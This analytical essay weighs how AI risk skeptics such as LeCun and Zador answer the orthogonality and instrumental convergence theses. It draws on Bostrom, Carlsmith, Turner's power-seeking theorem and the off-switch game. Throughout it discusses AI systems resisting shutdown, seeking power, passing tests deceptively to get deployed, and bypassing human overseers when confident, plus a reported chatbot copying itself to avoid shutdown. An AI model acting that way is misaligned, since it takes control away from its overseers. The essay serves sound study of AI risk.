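# How Prominent AI Risk Skeptics Answer Instrumental Convergence and Orthogonality

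## The two theses and what it takes to answer them

The orthogonality thesis is that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still have almost any goal, including a pointless or harmful one. The instrumental convergence thesis is that a few things, such as staying in operation and having resources, help with so many goals that machines built for quite different purposes would tend to pursue them. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave both claims their standard wording in 2012. Much of the argument that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control depends on these claims, since on this view a machine could end up working against people without malice or a malfunction.

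Many eminent people reject the argument. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is probably the best known, and the psychologist Steven Pinker is another. "Skeptic" here means someone who publicly holds that a takeover by misaligned AI (AI whose goals do not match what people want from it) is very unlikely or not worth worrying about now. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who estimates a 99% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI, with LeCun, who thinks the chance is effectively zero. Informed people who disagree this much may be arguing about different claims, and checking this requires stating the claims exactly.

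### Intelligence as skill at reaching goals

Both theses depend on a narrow meaning of "intelligence". After comparing many definitions in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In this literature, an agent is anything that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) quotes several similar definitions by other AI researchers, including "achieving complex goals in complex environments". Bostrom uses the word similarly in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), to mean something like "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general".

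Bostrom deliberately chose the narrow meaning of "intelligence". In ordinary speech, the word also covers good sense about what is worth wanting. To separate the two, he borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. When he plans ahead, this man will accept agony on a Tuesday to avoid a slight ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought the preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be superb at working out how to get the odd things he wants, and this skill is what matters for predicting what a powerful system will do. A critic may prefer the richer meaning, but a conclusion about intelligence in that sense does not affect Bostrom's claim.

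### What Bostrom and Omohundro claimed

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. He describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". His examples include a very intelligent system whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, and another whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi.

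Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very dim system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that could rewrite itself and badly wanted to be stupid might not stay clever for long. He adds a more important qualification in a footnote, where he writes that the thesis concerns what is logically possible and that it does not follow that anyone could easily give a superintelligent system whatever goal they liked. The thesis alone therefore does not establish how likely a real system is to have bad goals. But if it is true, we cannot assume that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to want the right things. Bostrom also thinks that a machine devoted to digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with humane values, but that is a separate claim about engineering that needs its own support.

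Instrumental convergence concerns instrumental goals, or subgoals, which an agent pursues because they help it reach a final goal. Bostrom's thesis is that some instrumental goals are convergent, meaning that reaching them would improve an agent's prospects "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He names five. An agent has a reason to preserve itself, because it can still work toward its goal later if it still exists. It also has a reason to guard the goal against alteration, because it is more likely to work toward the goal later if it still has it. The other three are better reasoning, better technology and more resources, which an agent has much the same reasons to seek.

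The qualifiers "wide range" and "many" are easy to overlook, and Bostrom is not entirely consistent about them. Just before the formal statement, he writes of goals that "almost any intelligent agent" would be likely to pursue. Still, he gives exceptions for each of the main instrumental goals. An agent might change its own final goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more intelligence, and a latecomer among equally powerful rivals may find no resources left to claim. A single goal or situation in which survival or wealth is useless therefore does not refute the thesis.

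Bostrom credits the idea to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives*, published in a conference volume in February 2008, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and their goals, and acquire resources. In March 2008 he presented the argument in a talk, using a chess-playing robot as his example. The transcript, which Omohundro (2009) posted as *AGI-08 Talk*, shows how heavily he relied on economics. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, spending time and energy without ever improving its position by its own standards, and others can exploit it. A system able to rewrite itself would want to remove such flaws. In the limit, Omohundro argued, it would behave like the rational agent of economic theory, which scores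 outcomes by how much it wants them and picks the action with the highest expected score.

Bostrom relies far less on this step. He observes that an agent that never expects to meet a cunning bookmaker loses little by having somewhat incoherent beliefs, and may save effort by not correcting them. An objection to Omohundro's economics can therefore be sound without applying to Bostrom's version.

### A goal without a drive

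The word "drives" in Omohundro's title has caused some confusion. He defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", which describes behavior, but most readers take a drive to be a built-in motive such as hunger, fear of death or the wish to dominate. From here on, "drive" is used only in that everyday sense. Bostrom pointed out the problem in 2012, writing that the word suggests a felt tug that willpower might resist, and that nobody would say a typical human being has a drive to fill out a tax return.

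Filing a tax return illustrates instrumental convergence. Suppose a woman wants to keep her house and see her children through school. She files because she believes that not filing would bring fines and legal trouble, which would get in the way of both goals. She doesn't value filing for its own sake, evolution gave her no instinct for it, and she would stop if the government abolished the tax. Her neighbor, who cares only about sailing, files too. They have different final goals but the same instrumental goal, and each needed only a final goal, a correct belief about what would get in its way, and the ability to act on that belief.

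A machine can come to plan for its own survival in the same way. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced the argument to a conditional about his robot. If its goal is to play good chess, and it plays none once somebody turns it off, then it should try to stay on. (The best-known variant is Stuart Russell's robot that cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead.) This reasoning does not require fear, but it does require the robot to have a goal that reaches into the future, understand that people can switch it off, and be able to affect whether they do. If any of these conditions fails, the conclusion does not follow, so a skeptic can fairly ask whether real systems meet them.

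### From useful to catastrophic

Bostrom's formal statement runs from the usefulness of certain things to the prediction that agents will pursue them, with the word "implying" in between. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the argument, pulls the two apart. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also adds a stronger claim that, in his view, the case for catastrophe cannot do without. The three form a ladder, with the weakest claim at the bottom:

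- Goal Realization: certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its final goal, and this holds across many goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that their success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

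Thorstad illustrates the gaps with money. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, and he pursues it to a degree, since he hopes to collect his salary every month. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. And hardly anyone seeks control of the whole world, which most people find rather unappealing. To get from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit, one has to know what else the agent cares about. Getting to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit also requires some reason to think that these other concerns would not stop the agent even if the harm to humanity were total.

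An objection can therefore refute the stronger claims and leave the weaker ones intact. For example, a system that schedules a hospital's operating theaters might do it better if nobody ever switched it off. Goal Realization would then be true of it. If its designers gave it such a strong preference for deferring to the staff that it never acted to stay on, Goal Pursuit would be false of it. If it only sent the administrator a message arguing against the shutdown, it would be pursuing its own continued operation, but in a way that threatened nobody. Someone who cites such systems makes an important point about risk but does not show that staying on is useless to a scheduler.

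Several critics accept part of the ladder in this way. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that even agents with randomly chosen desires would lean toward preserving those desires, as Bostrom conjectured, but does not find the same for power-seeking. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that there is "at least an element of truth" in the idea that power helps with most goals. But he doubts that this idea predicts much unless we know an agent's final goals, because in many situations the agent's options can't be clearly ranked by how much power they give. He adds that the idea predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which are the agents that worry people most.

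Thorstad's top rung may be slightly stronger than the proponents need. The version of the risk argument that he takes from Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who defends it, requires only that "some" misaligned systems seek power over humans in high-impact ways, and one sufficiently capable system might be enough. But establishing the top rung would not complete the proponents' case. As Tarsney reconstructs it, they must also show that developers cannot be very confident, before releasing a system, that they have trained out the tendency to seek power, and that a superhuman agent which valued power would do catastrophic harm. Orthogonality bears on the first of these claims, because developers could relax as their systems improved if high intelligence guaranteed good goals. Without that guarantee, they have to get the goals right by some other means, and how hard that would be is a separate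 question.

### Straw men and weak men

With so many versions in circulation, a critic can reason faultlessly and still answer the wrong one. Textbooks call this the straw man fallacy, in which a critic attacks a distorted version of an opponent's argument instead of the real one. Talisse and Aikin (2006), in *Two Forms of the Straw Man*, argued that the fallacy has a second form. According to Ribeiro's (2008) summary in *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?*, a critic can misrepresent a particular argument, or misrepresent the state of a whole debate by choosing a relatively weak opponent to answer.

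Philosophers now call the version that works by selection a weak man. *Don't Feed The Trolls* (Aikin and Casey, 2014) describes a critic who picks the weakest argument the other side really makes, defeats it, and then draws a larger conclusion about the other side. In its example, one speaker defends local food because it needs less petroleum-based fertilizer, saves on transport and supports nearby farms. The other shows that the fuel savings in transport are tiny and calls the whole movement ludicrous. The second speaker may be right about fuel and may have quoted the first exactly.

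Both faults have obvious counterparts in the debate about AI. Crediting Bostrom with the view that intelligence makes machines want to dominate would be a straw man, since he says outright that an artificial mind need not care about its own survival for its own sake. It would be a weak man to refute a columnist who does expect robots to resent their masters, and then conclude that nothing remains to worry about. Refuting the columnist is not a fault in itself, and it is useful when many people believe the bad argument. For Aikin and Casey, the fault lies in using the easy victory to close the discussion early or to suggest that the other side does not deserve a hearing.

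They also describe the reverse error, which they call the iron man. The politician Eric Cantor denied in a television interview that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes, which the interviewer, Lesley Stahl, knew was false. A blogger then defended Cantor by substituting a much better claim, that taxes fell on balance under Reagan. This made Stahl look ill-informed, though she had been right about what Cantor said. The same error is easy to make with arguments about AI because their defenders keep improving them. For example, someone who answered Omohundro's wording in 2010 did not misrepresent the more careful wording that Bostrom published two years later.

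### Four questions for any answer

Judging an answer fairly comes down to four questions.

1. Does the skeptic state the argument as its holders do? The comparison should be with what those holders had published, or had said to the skeptic directly, by that date.
2. Which premise does the answer deny? It might be orthogonality, one of the rungs on Thorstad's ladder, or something further along, such as the assumption that people will build goal-directed systems at all. Some answers turn out to deny none of these.
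3. Does the reason given bear on that premise? That powerful AI is a long way off may be a good reason to work on something else this year. It has no bearing on whether a chess robot would play more chess by staying on.
4. What does the skeptic say to the reply? A remark on social media is often a rough first attempt, and the better evidence is what happens to it once a competent opponent has answered. Silence at that point proves little, since people drop arguments for all sorts of reasons.

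Proponents face these questions too, and they don't always answer them well. In his 2016 post, for example, Omohundro reports that audience members had stood up "red in the face" to shout objections at him, that others had blamed an insufficiently "feminine" view of intelligence, and that his nine-year-old nephew found the logic easy. These people presumably existed, but using them to represent the opposition is close to a weak man, and the nephew is there to make the objectors look slow. Omohundro also moves quickly from what a chess robot "should" do, given its goal, to what systems in general will do, which is the step Thorstad asks proponents to defend. In the same post, he says he has seen no evidence that aligning a system's goals with human values is extremely hard, a concession that critics of the argument seldom mention.

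### How many researchers have met the argument

Surveys of AI researchers more often measure worry than knowledge. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which a University College London team questioned over 4,000 people. Only 3% of the researchers named existential risk when asked an open question about what worried them most. Such a figure doesn't distinguish researchers who have weighed the argument and rejected it from those who never came across it or who take it seriously but worry more about a more immediate problem.

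Field's survey is more useful here because Field asked about familiarity directly. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. About two thirds were academics. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, compared with 70% of the academics. Another 21% of all respondents knew the concept well or fairly well. The abstract reports that 21% "had heard of" it, which does not match the detailed results and makes respondents look less familiar with the concept than they were. For comparison, 33% had at most heard of the AI alignment problem.

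Someone can accept the idea without knowing the term. Just over half the respondents, 51%, agreed that "self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs". On a five-point scale of agreement, safety researchers averaged 3.71 on this statement and academics 3.35. The two groups differed far more on whether people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, averaging 1.29 and 2.93. But the statement about self-preservation combines two things that Bostrom took care to separate. Someone who understood him perfectly might disagree with it, because a system can have a reason to stay on without any such drive emerging. The responses are therefore poor evidence of whether respondents accept or reject instrumental convergence.

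Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. The data support this only weakly. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation in their answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field also had participants read a short passage, in some cases an excerpt in which Russell sets out the problem, and their opinions barely changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that skeptics only need to hear the argument.

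The sample has limits, most of which Field acknowledges. About nine in ten of those invited did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the respondents, about ten people at most, and most of them came through the Cambridge fellowship where Field ran the project. Only 87 participants reached the final third of the questions. The results date from February 2025, and familiarity may well have grown since. They are also not evidence about LeCun or Pinker, who have both argued the matter publicly with its proponents.

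## The case for both theses at full strength

Judging the skeptics' answers requires a specific argument to compare them with. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives probably the most explicit one. Carlsmith wrote the paper for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He broke the argument into six premises, each of which takes the earlier ones as given, and assigned each premise a probability, partly so that people who disagree can say which step they reject.

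The argument concerns AI systems with three abilities. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to reach goals. They also understand the world well enough to see how gaining power over people would affect those plans. The labels in the table come from Thorstad.

| Premise | What happens by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Thesis involved |
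|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | Neither |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | Neither |
| Alignment Difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways prove much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Both |
| Power-Seeking | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Instrumental convergence |
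| Disempowerment | The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Instrumental convergence |
| Catastrophe | This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Orthogonality |

The six figures multiply to about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added that his estimate had risen above 10%. He calls the numbers unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

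Instrumental convergence is the main reason to believe Power-Seeking. It also supports Alignment Difficulty, because it is hard to think of useful goals that power would not serve, and it is relevant to Disempowerment, which depends on how far systems would go to get power. Orthogonality supports Alignment Difficulty too, because it implies that intelligent systems won't necessarily have good goals. It also matters for Catastrophe, because if machines inevitably developed good goals, they might run the future well without us. Neither thesis is relevant to Possibility or Incentives.

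A successful answer to instrumental convergence would therefore greatly lower the estimate of risk. A skeptic who accepted Carlsmith's other figures but cut Power-Seeking from 65% to 5% would put the risk at about 0.4%.

### Intelligence without good goals

Carlsmith supports orthogonality with an example from chess. Suppose someone builds a program to lose at chess, as players try to do in suicide chess. Making it more intelligent will make it better at losing. There is no reason to expect it to notice that it ought to be winning, or reducing poverty, even if it has learned exactly what people mean by "good" and "ought".

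The example separates knowing what is good from being motivated to do it. Carlsmith expects capable systems to understand human wishes very well, because this helps with almost any task that involves people. Orthogonality implies only that a system can understand those wishes without being motivated to fulfill them. The claim that advanced AI will know what we mean therefore doesn't refute the thesis.

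Carlsmith himself points out a weakness here. Bostrom's thesis covers only what is possible in principle, so it could be true even if intelligent systems nearly always ended up with similar goals in practice. The risk argument also needs the claim that any tendency toward similar goals is too weak to rely on. Carlsmith thinks the "intrinsic rightness" of some goals is a bad reason to expect such a tendency. He finds other possible reasons, such as the advantages of cooperating, harder to assess, but remarks that the atrocities committed by intelligent, strategic humans are not reassuring. A skeptic who showed that ordinary training reliably gives capable systems decent goals would have a good answer to the risk argument without refuting Bostrom's thesis.

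### Power as a means

A system can have a bad goal without seeking power. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its goal leads it to supply only one during certain storms. The flaw could do serious harm, but it wouldn't threaten humanity's future. The danger would be much greater if the system broke into other computers to plan its deliveries better, or resisted engineers who tried to take the grid away from it.

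His version of instrumental convergence connects the two cases. If a system understands its situation and plans strategically toward a flawed goal, then "in general and by default" we should expect it to seek power in unintended ways at least sometimes. Power helps with most goals, and such a system can see that.

Carlsmith treats this as an empirical claim that could turn out false. Training might produce a system that never considers plans to seize power, or one with a goal by which such plans score very badly. He would welcome either result. But he calls the first "a delicate dance", because the system would have to understand how power works and use that understanding in its other plans, yet consistently overlook plans to seize power.

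Humans seem to be a counterexample to instrumental convergence, since most of us do not spend our lives pursuing power. Carlsmith replies that few people try to start a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. How much power an agent seeks depends on how hard power is to get as well as on the agent's goals, and a machine with superhuman abilities may get it easily. This is a good reply to anyone who infers that machines would not seek much power because most humans don't. It is weaker against Thorstad's example of the bank he would not rob, where his other values stop him.

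Very simple systems already learn to control resources. OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The trainers rewarded hiders only for staying out of sight and seekers only for spotting them. The hiders learned to lock blocks in place as barriers, and later to take the ramps before the seekers could use them to climb over. As Carlsmith says, it isn't clear how much planning this involved, and the trainers were doing nothing to discourage it. But it does show that the structure of a task can lead agents to seek resources even when nobody rewards them directly for it.

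### A theorem about keeping options open

A critic may still suspect that people who tell such stories are projecting human ambition onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Alexander Turner, Logan Smith and colleagues (2019) cited LeCun and Pinker, among others, on this suspicion and looked for a mathematical result that would settle it.

They worked with Markov decision processes (MDPs), which are mathematical models of choice. An MDP has a set of possible world states and a set of actions. For each state and action, it gives the probability of moving to each possible next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the highest expected reward. The reward function represents the agent's final goal, and it can be as complex as anyone likes because every state has its own number.

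Turner and colleagues kept the states and moves fixed and asked what happens as the rewards vary. For example, an agent can go left into shutdown, or go right and choose one of three other end states. Whichever state it enters, it stays there forever. Suppose that only the final state matters, and that we draw the four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero. Each of the four states is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best one time in four and going right is best three times in four. If going right led to 999 end states instead of three, shutdown would be best one time in a thousand.

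The theorem does not require random draws. If a reward function gives the four end states the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, we can arrange those values among the states in 24 ways. The 3 lands on shutdown in six of these arrangements and on A, B or C in the other eighteen. Turner and colleagues use this kind of shuffling to define "most reward functions". An action does at least as well as another for most reward functions if, whichever reward function we start from, at least as many of its shuffled versions favor that action as favor the other.

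The proof pairs each arrangement that favors shutdown with one that favors going right. When shutdown has the highest reward, swapping its reward with A's produces the partner. No two arrangements get the same partner, so at least as many arrangements favor going right as favor shutdown. The arrangements in which B or C has the highest reward are left unpaired, so strictly more arrangements favor going right. The same reasoning works in far larger environments, provided that the larger branch contains a copy of the smaller one. It contains a copy if relabeling states could turn every option in the smaller branch into an option in the larger.

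In the mathematics, shutdown is a state like any other. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward tends not to stay in any one state forever, because there are so many others. A robot, for example, tends not to idle forever in the exact center of a room. It can still cross the center on its way elsewhere, but it can't leave shutdown, so the only way to avoid staying there is never to enter. For most reward functions, the optimal policy therefore avoids shutdown.

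Turner and colleagues apply this to the game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. They keep the maze and the ghosts but discard the game's scoring, so the rewards could be anything. For most reward functions, it is still better in the long run to avoid being caught immediately, because being caught leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. But if the agent cared only about its next state, and we drew every state's reward from the same distribution, neither direction at the fork would be favored.

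Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as roughly how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent in shutdown can expect ½, while an agent free to choose among three end states can expect ¾, the average of the best of three draws. Defining power this way does not by itself imply that optimal policies seek it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an environment in which one action leads to more power than another, ¾ against ⅔, but has only one chance in three of being optimal.

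The theorem concerns optimal policies in finite models, and it counts reward functions regardless of how likely developers are to produce them, so its relevance to trained systems is open to dispute. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at other agents' expense. But they did answer the suspicion they started from by showing, without assuming anything about human psychology, that an agent can have reason to avoid shutdown because of how its options are laid out.

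### How training could produce the wrong goal

Developers deliberately choose an objective, meaning the quantity they design or train a system to maximize or minimize, and they try to choose a good one. Proponents of the risk argument think this can go wrong in two ways, even when developers are careful.

In reward misspecification, the objective itself is wrong. Carlsmith mentions an AI system that was supposed to learn to finish a boat race. Its trainers rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the course, presumably as a measure of progress, and it learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks over and over. This mistake is easy to correct once someone has watched the boat, but Carlsmith worries about systems whose behavior people can't fully follow. We value advanced AI partly because it finds solutions we would not have thought of, which also makes it hard to foresee how it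 will satisfy an imperfect measure.

In goal misgeneralization, the training objective may be exactly right, but the system learns a different goal that coincided with it during training. Thorstad reports an experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues in which an agent trained to open chests with keys learned the goal of collecting keys alongside the goal of opening chests. When the experimenters put it where keys were plentiful, it gathered keys and ignored the chests. This can happen because training selects for behavior, and different goals can produce the same behavior during training. Carlsmith adds that the unintended goal may have an advantage because it may be simpler to learn or give quicker feedback than the intended one.

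A capable system might also behave well for the wrong reasons. Carlsmith borrows an example in which people train sophisticated agents to obtain bananas in an environment where this requires a good understanding of human beings. The agents might understand perfectly what people mean by aligned behavior, and might behave that way as long as people gave them bananas for it. They would do well on tests, but their goal would still be bananas. A system whose goal reached far enough into the future could have reason to pass its tests in order to be deployed.

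None of this shows that a wrong goal is likely, and Carlsmith gives Alignment Difficulty only 40%. He thinks that training hard against any visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that developers might search for situations that bring out a bad goal, or learn to read a system's goals from its internal states. He also allows that the systems that do best in training could be the ones whose goals actually match their trainers' goals. Thorstad objects that the recorded failures involve very simple systems and fall far short of the misalignment a catastrophe would require. The boat and the keys show that both failures happen, but they are poor evidence of how often the failures would happen in systems that understand their instructions.

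The argument does not require reckless developers, either. Carlsmith compares the situation to a market in which the only tables anyone knows how to make cheaply are flammable. Customers would be just as happy with fire-resistant tables, but manufacturers still have an incentive to make flammable ones. Similarly, a company might deploy a system because it is very useful and has passed every test, or because a less cautious competitor is about to deploy one.

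### The off-switch game

The arguments so far assume that an agent is certain of its goal, and the argument that it would resist shutdown depends heavily on this assumption. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) showed that an agent unsure of its objective can have an incentive to let a human switch it off. Russell co-wrote the paper, so this exception comes from a leading proponent of the risk argument.

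In the game, a robot wants to do whatever is best for a particular human but does not know exactly what that is. It is considering an action and has three choices. It can act at once and bypass the human, which is equivalent to disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot assigns a 0.6 chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 0.4 chance that it is worth −10. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits, and the human knows which case is true, she will allow the action when it is good and press the switch when it is bad. The expected value is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot does better by waiting and leaving the switch working, and the difference of 4 is the expected harm that the human prevents.

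Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this in general. If the human always chooses correctly, the robot never loses by waiting, and it strictly gains whenever it is unsure whether the action is good or bad. Uncertainty would make no difference if the robot couldn't learn more, since it could then treat the gamble as a sure 2 and go ahead. The human's decision to switch the robot off matters because she knows what she wants, so her decision carries information that an accidental shutdown would not.

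Real people make mistakes. If the human decides wrongly 10% of the time, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 5, still much better than the 2 from acting at once. But if the robot is 95% sure that its action is good, acting at once is worth 9 and waiting for the same human is worth only 8.5, so the robot has reason to bypass her. When the stakes are equal on both sides, waiting is better only if the human errs less often than the robot expects its own plan to be harmful. A robot that is certain its plan is good has reason to ignore anyone who might ever be wrong. Sometimes we would want the robot to ignore the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child an off switch.

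Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible about what people want, because such a robot is of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. They also assumed that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If it had another, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself.

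Later work has clarified the conditions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the human is imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that even an uncertain agent might not defer, because it might not value learning or might not be sure of learning what people actually prefer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a result by Milli and three of the original authors showing that, when the human is imperfectly rational, an agent that acts on its own estimate of her preferences can serve her better than one that follows her literal instructions. This result is a problem for anyone who hopes that machines will become more obedient as they understand people better.

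The game still shows that an agent with a goal need not resist shutdown. Whether it does depends on how it treats its objective, and a skeptic can fairly say that designers might build systems that treat theirs as a guess for people to correct. To answer the risk argument, the skeptic would also have to give some reason to expect training to produce such systems reliably, since that training could go wrong in the same ways as any other.

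### The strongest form of the argument

The strongest form of the argument concerns a system that makes long-range plans and understands its own situation. Training has given it a goal that differs in an important way from what people want, and tests have not revealed the difference. The system treats this goal as settled. If people shut it down or correct it, less of its goal will be achieved, so it has a reason to stop them. If it is capable enough to succeed without sacrificing too much, it may well try.

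This argument does not assume that the system has a drive for power, because control is useful to it only as a means to its goal. The goal may have many parts and include much of what people care about, as long as it leaves out or undervalues something important. The argument can apply even if the designers chose a sensible objective, tested the system thoroughly, and released it because it appeared to work.

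## The claim that machines have no drives unless someone builds them in

LeCun and many others reply that a machine has no drives unless someone builds them in. People try to stay alive and compete for status because they descend from animals that did. A computer has no such ancestors, so on this view it will fear death or want power only if an engineer decides that it should.

There is a good case for this claim. Natural selection favors creatures that protect themselves, and every known intelligence came from biological evolution, as the technologist Eric Drexler notes in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025). Our intuitions about what intelligent things want therefore come from an unusual sample. Machines already combine great skill with no concern for themselves, and we seem to suspect them of wanting things mainly when they talk, as Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the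 Santa Fe Institute, points out in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). People don't worry, for example, that the video generator Sora will resist being turned off before it finishes a clip.

The position is also a sound answer to much of the public talk about AI that describes machines as having a will of their own. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* the computer HAL kills astronauts to save itself, and in *The Terminator* the defense system Skynet starts a nuclear war. Outside fiction, the historian Yuval Noah Harari told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that AI agents "can acquire the will to survive". Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who takes the risk very seriously, told a London audience in 2025 that a chatbot which had copied itself to another server "really doesn't want to be shut down". According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had instructed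 that chatbot to achieve its goal at all costs and told it that nothing else mattered.

### LeCun and Zador's argument

The best-known statement of this position is *Don't Fear the Terminator*, which LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published in Scientific American in September 2019.

1. Intelligence is a means. It is the ability to acquire and use knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and it does not supply the goal. Like horns or claws, it can help an animal survive, but it no more creates a wish to dominate than horns do.
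2. The goals of surviving and reproducing come from natural selection, which wired them into the nervous systems of even the simplest animals as instincts.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct.
4. In AI, intelligence and survival are therefore "decoupled", and intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

LeCun and Zador conclude that an accidental takeover is unlikely, but they expect people to turn AI into weapons, and they worry about lost jobs and growing inequality. They think that even in the worst case, a world war fought by superintelligent robots, the robots would remain under human command.

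LeCun and Zador also explain why so many people expect intelligent machines to seek dominance. Intelligence was key to social dominance among our primate ancestors, so we tend to assume that the two always go together. They suggest that if we had evolved from elephants or orangutans, we might associate intelligence with cooperation instead. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Orangutans mostly live alone. The females do not seek dominance, and the males occasionally fight over them. LeCun and Zador infer that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

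The comparison between the sexes is the best part of this argument. Male and female elephants presumably differ little in intelligence but a great deal in how much they fight for rank, so intelligence alone can't explain the fighting. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a machine will become ambitious simply by being clever enough.

The comparison with animals is a much weaker objection to instrumental convergence. By LeCun and Zador's account, male elephants seek dominance where it benefits them. Proponents expect a similar pattern in machines, except that a machine would work out the advantage by planning instead of inheriting a tendency to fight. The animal examples also concern only dominance. A solitary orangutan has no interest in ruling other orangutans, but it still looks for food and avoids danger. The comparison doesn't address survival and resources, the instrumental goals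 that matter most to the argument about shutdown.

### One thesis without the other

The argument starts from the premise that intelligence does not come with any particular drive, which is very close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. LeCun and Zador find this reassuring because it means that intelligence alone won't make a machine want to dominate. Bostrom took it as a warning, since a machine could be intelligent without wanting to be good. Both inferences are fair, but we can't predict from either one what a machine will do once it has a goal.

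LeCun and Zador's fourth step assumes that a system serving a goal we set will have no reason of its own to resist us. They do not mention instrumental convergence, although Omohundro and Bostrom had argued that serving the goal could itself give the system such a reason. The step also assumes that the system ends up with the goal we set. The boat that circled for points and the agent that hoarded keys give some reason to doubt this.

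The article omitted the argument even though Omohundro's paper was eleven years old by then and Russell had used the argument against LeCun by name in an interview with Vanity Fair. Russell called LeCun's view of self-preservation "simply and mathematically false" and said that people had explained this to LeCun "in very simple terms". LeCun quoted the passage in the Facebook debate that the article set off, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces.

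In fairness, LeCun and Zador were writing a short opinion piece for general readers. They say people seem to worry most about "power-hungry robots" that decide for themselves to take over the world, and they answer that fear well. But they also conclude that we "dramatically overestimate" the threat of accidental takeover in general, which doesn't follow from refuting one bad reason to expect it. This is the weak man that Aikin and Casey describe. The article doesn't address any of the three claims on Thorstad's ladder.

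### Evolution as one source of self-preservation

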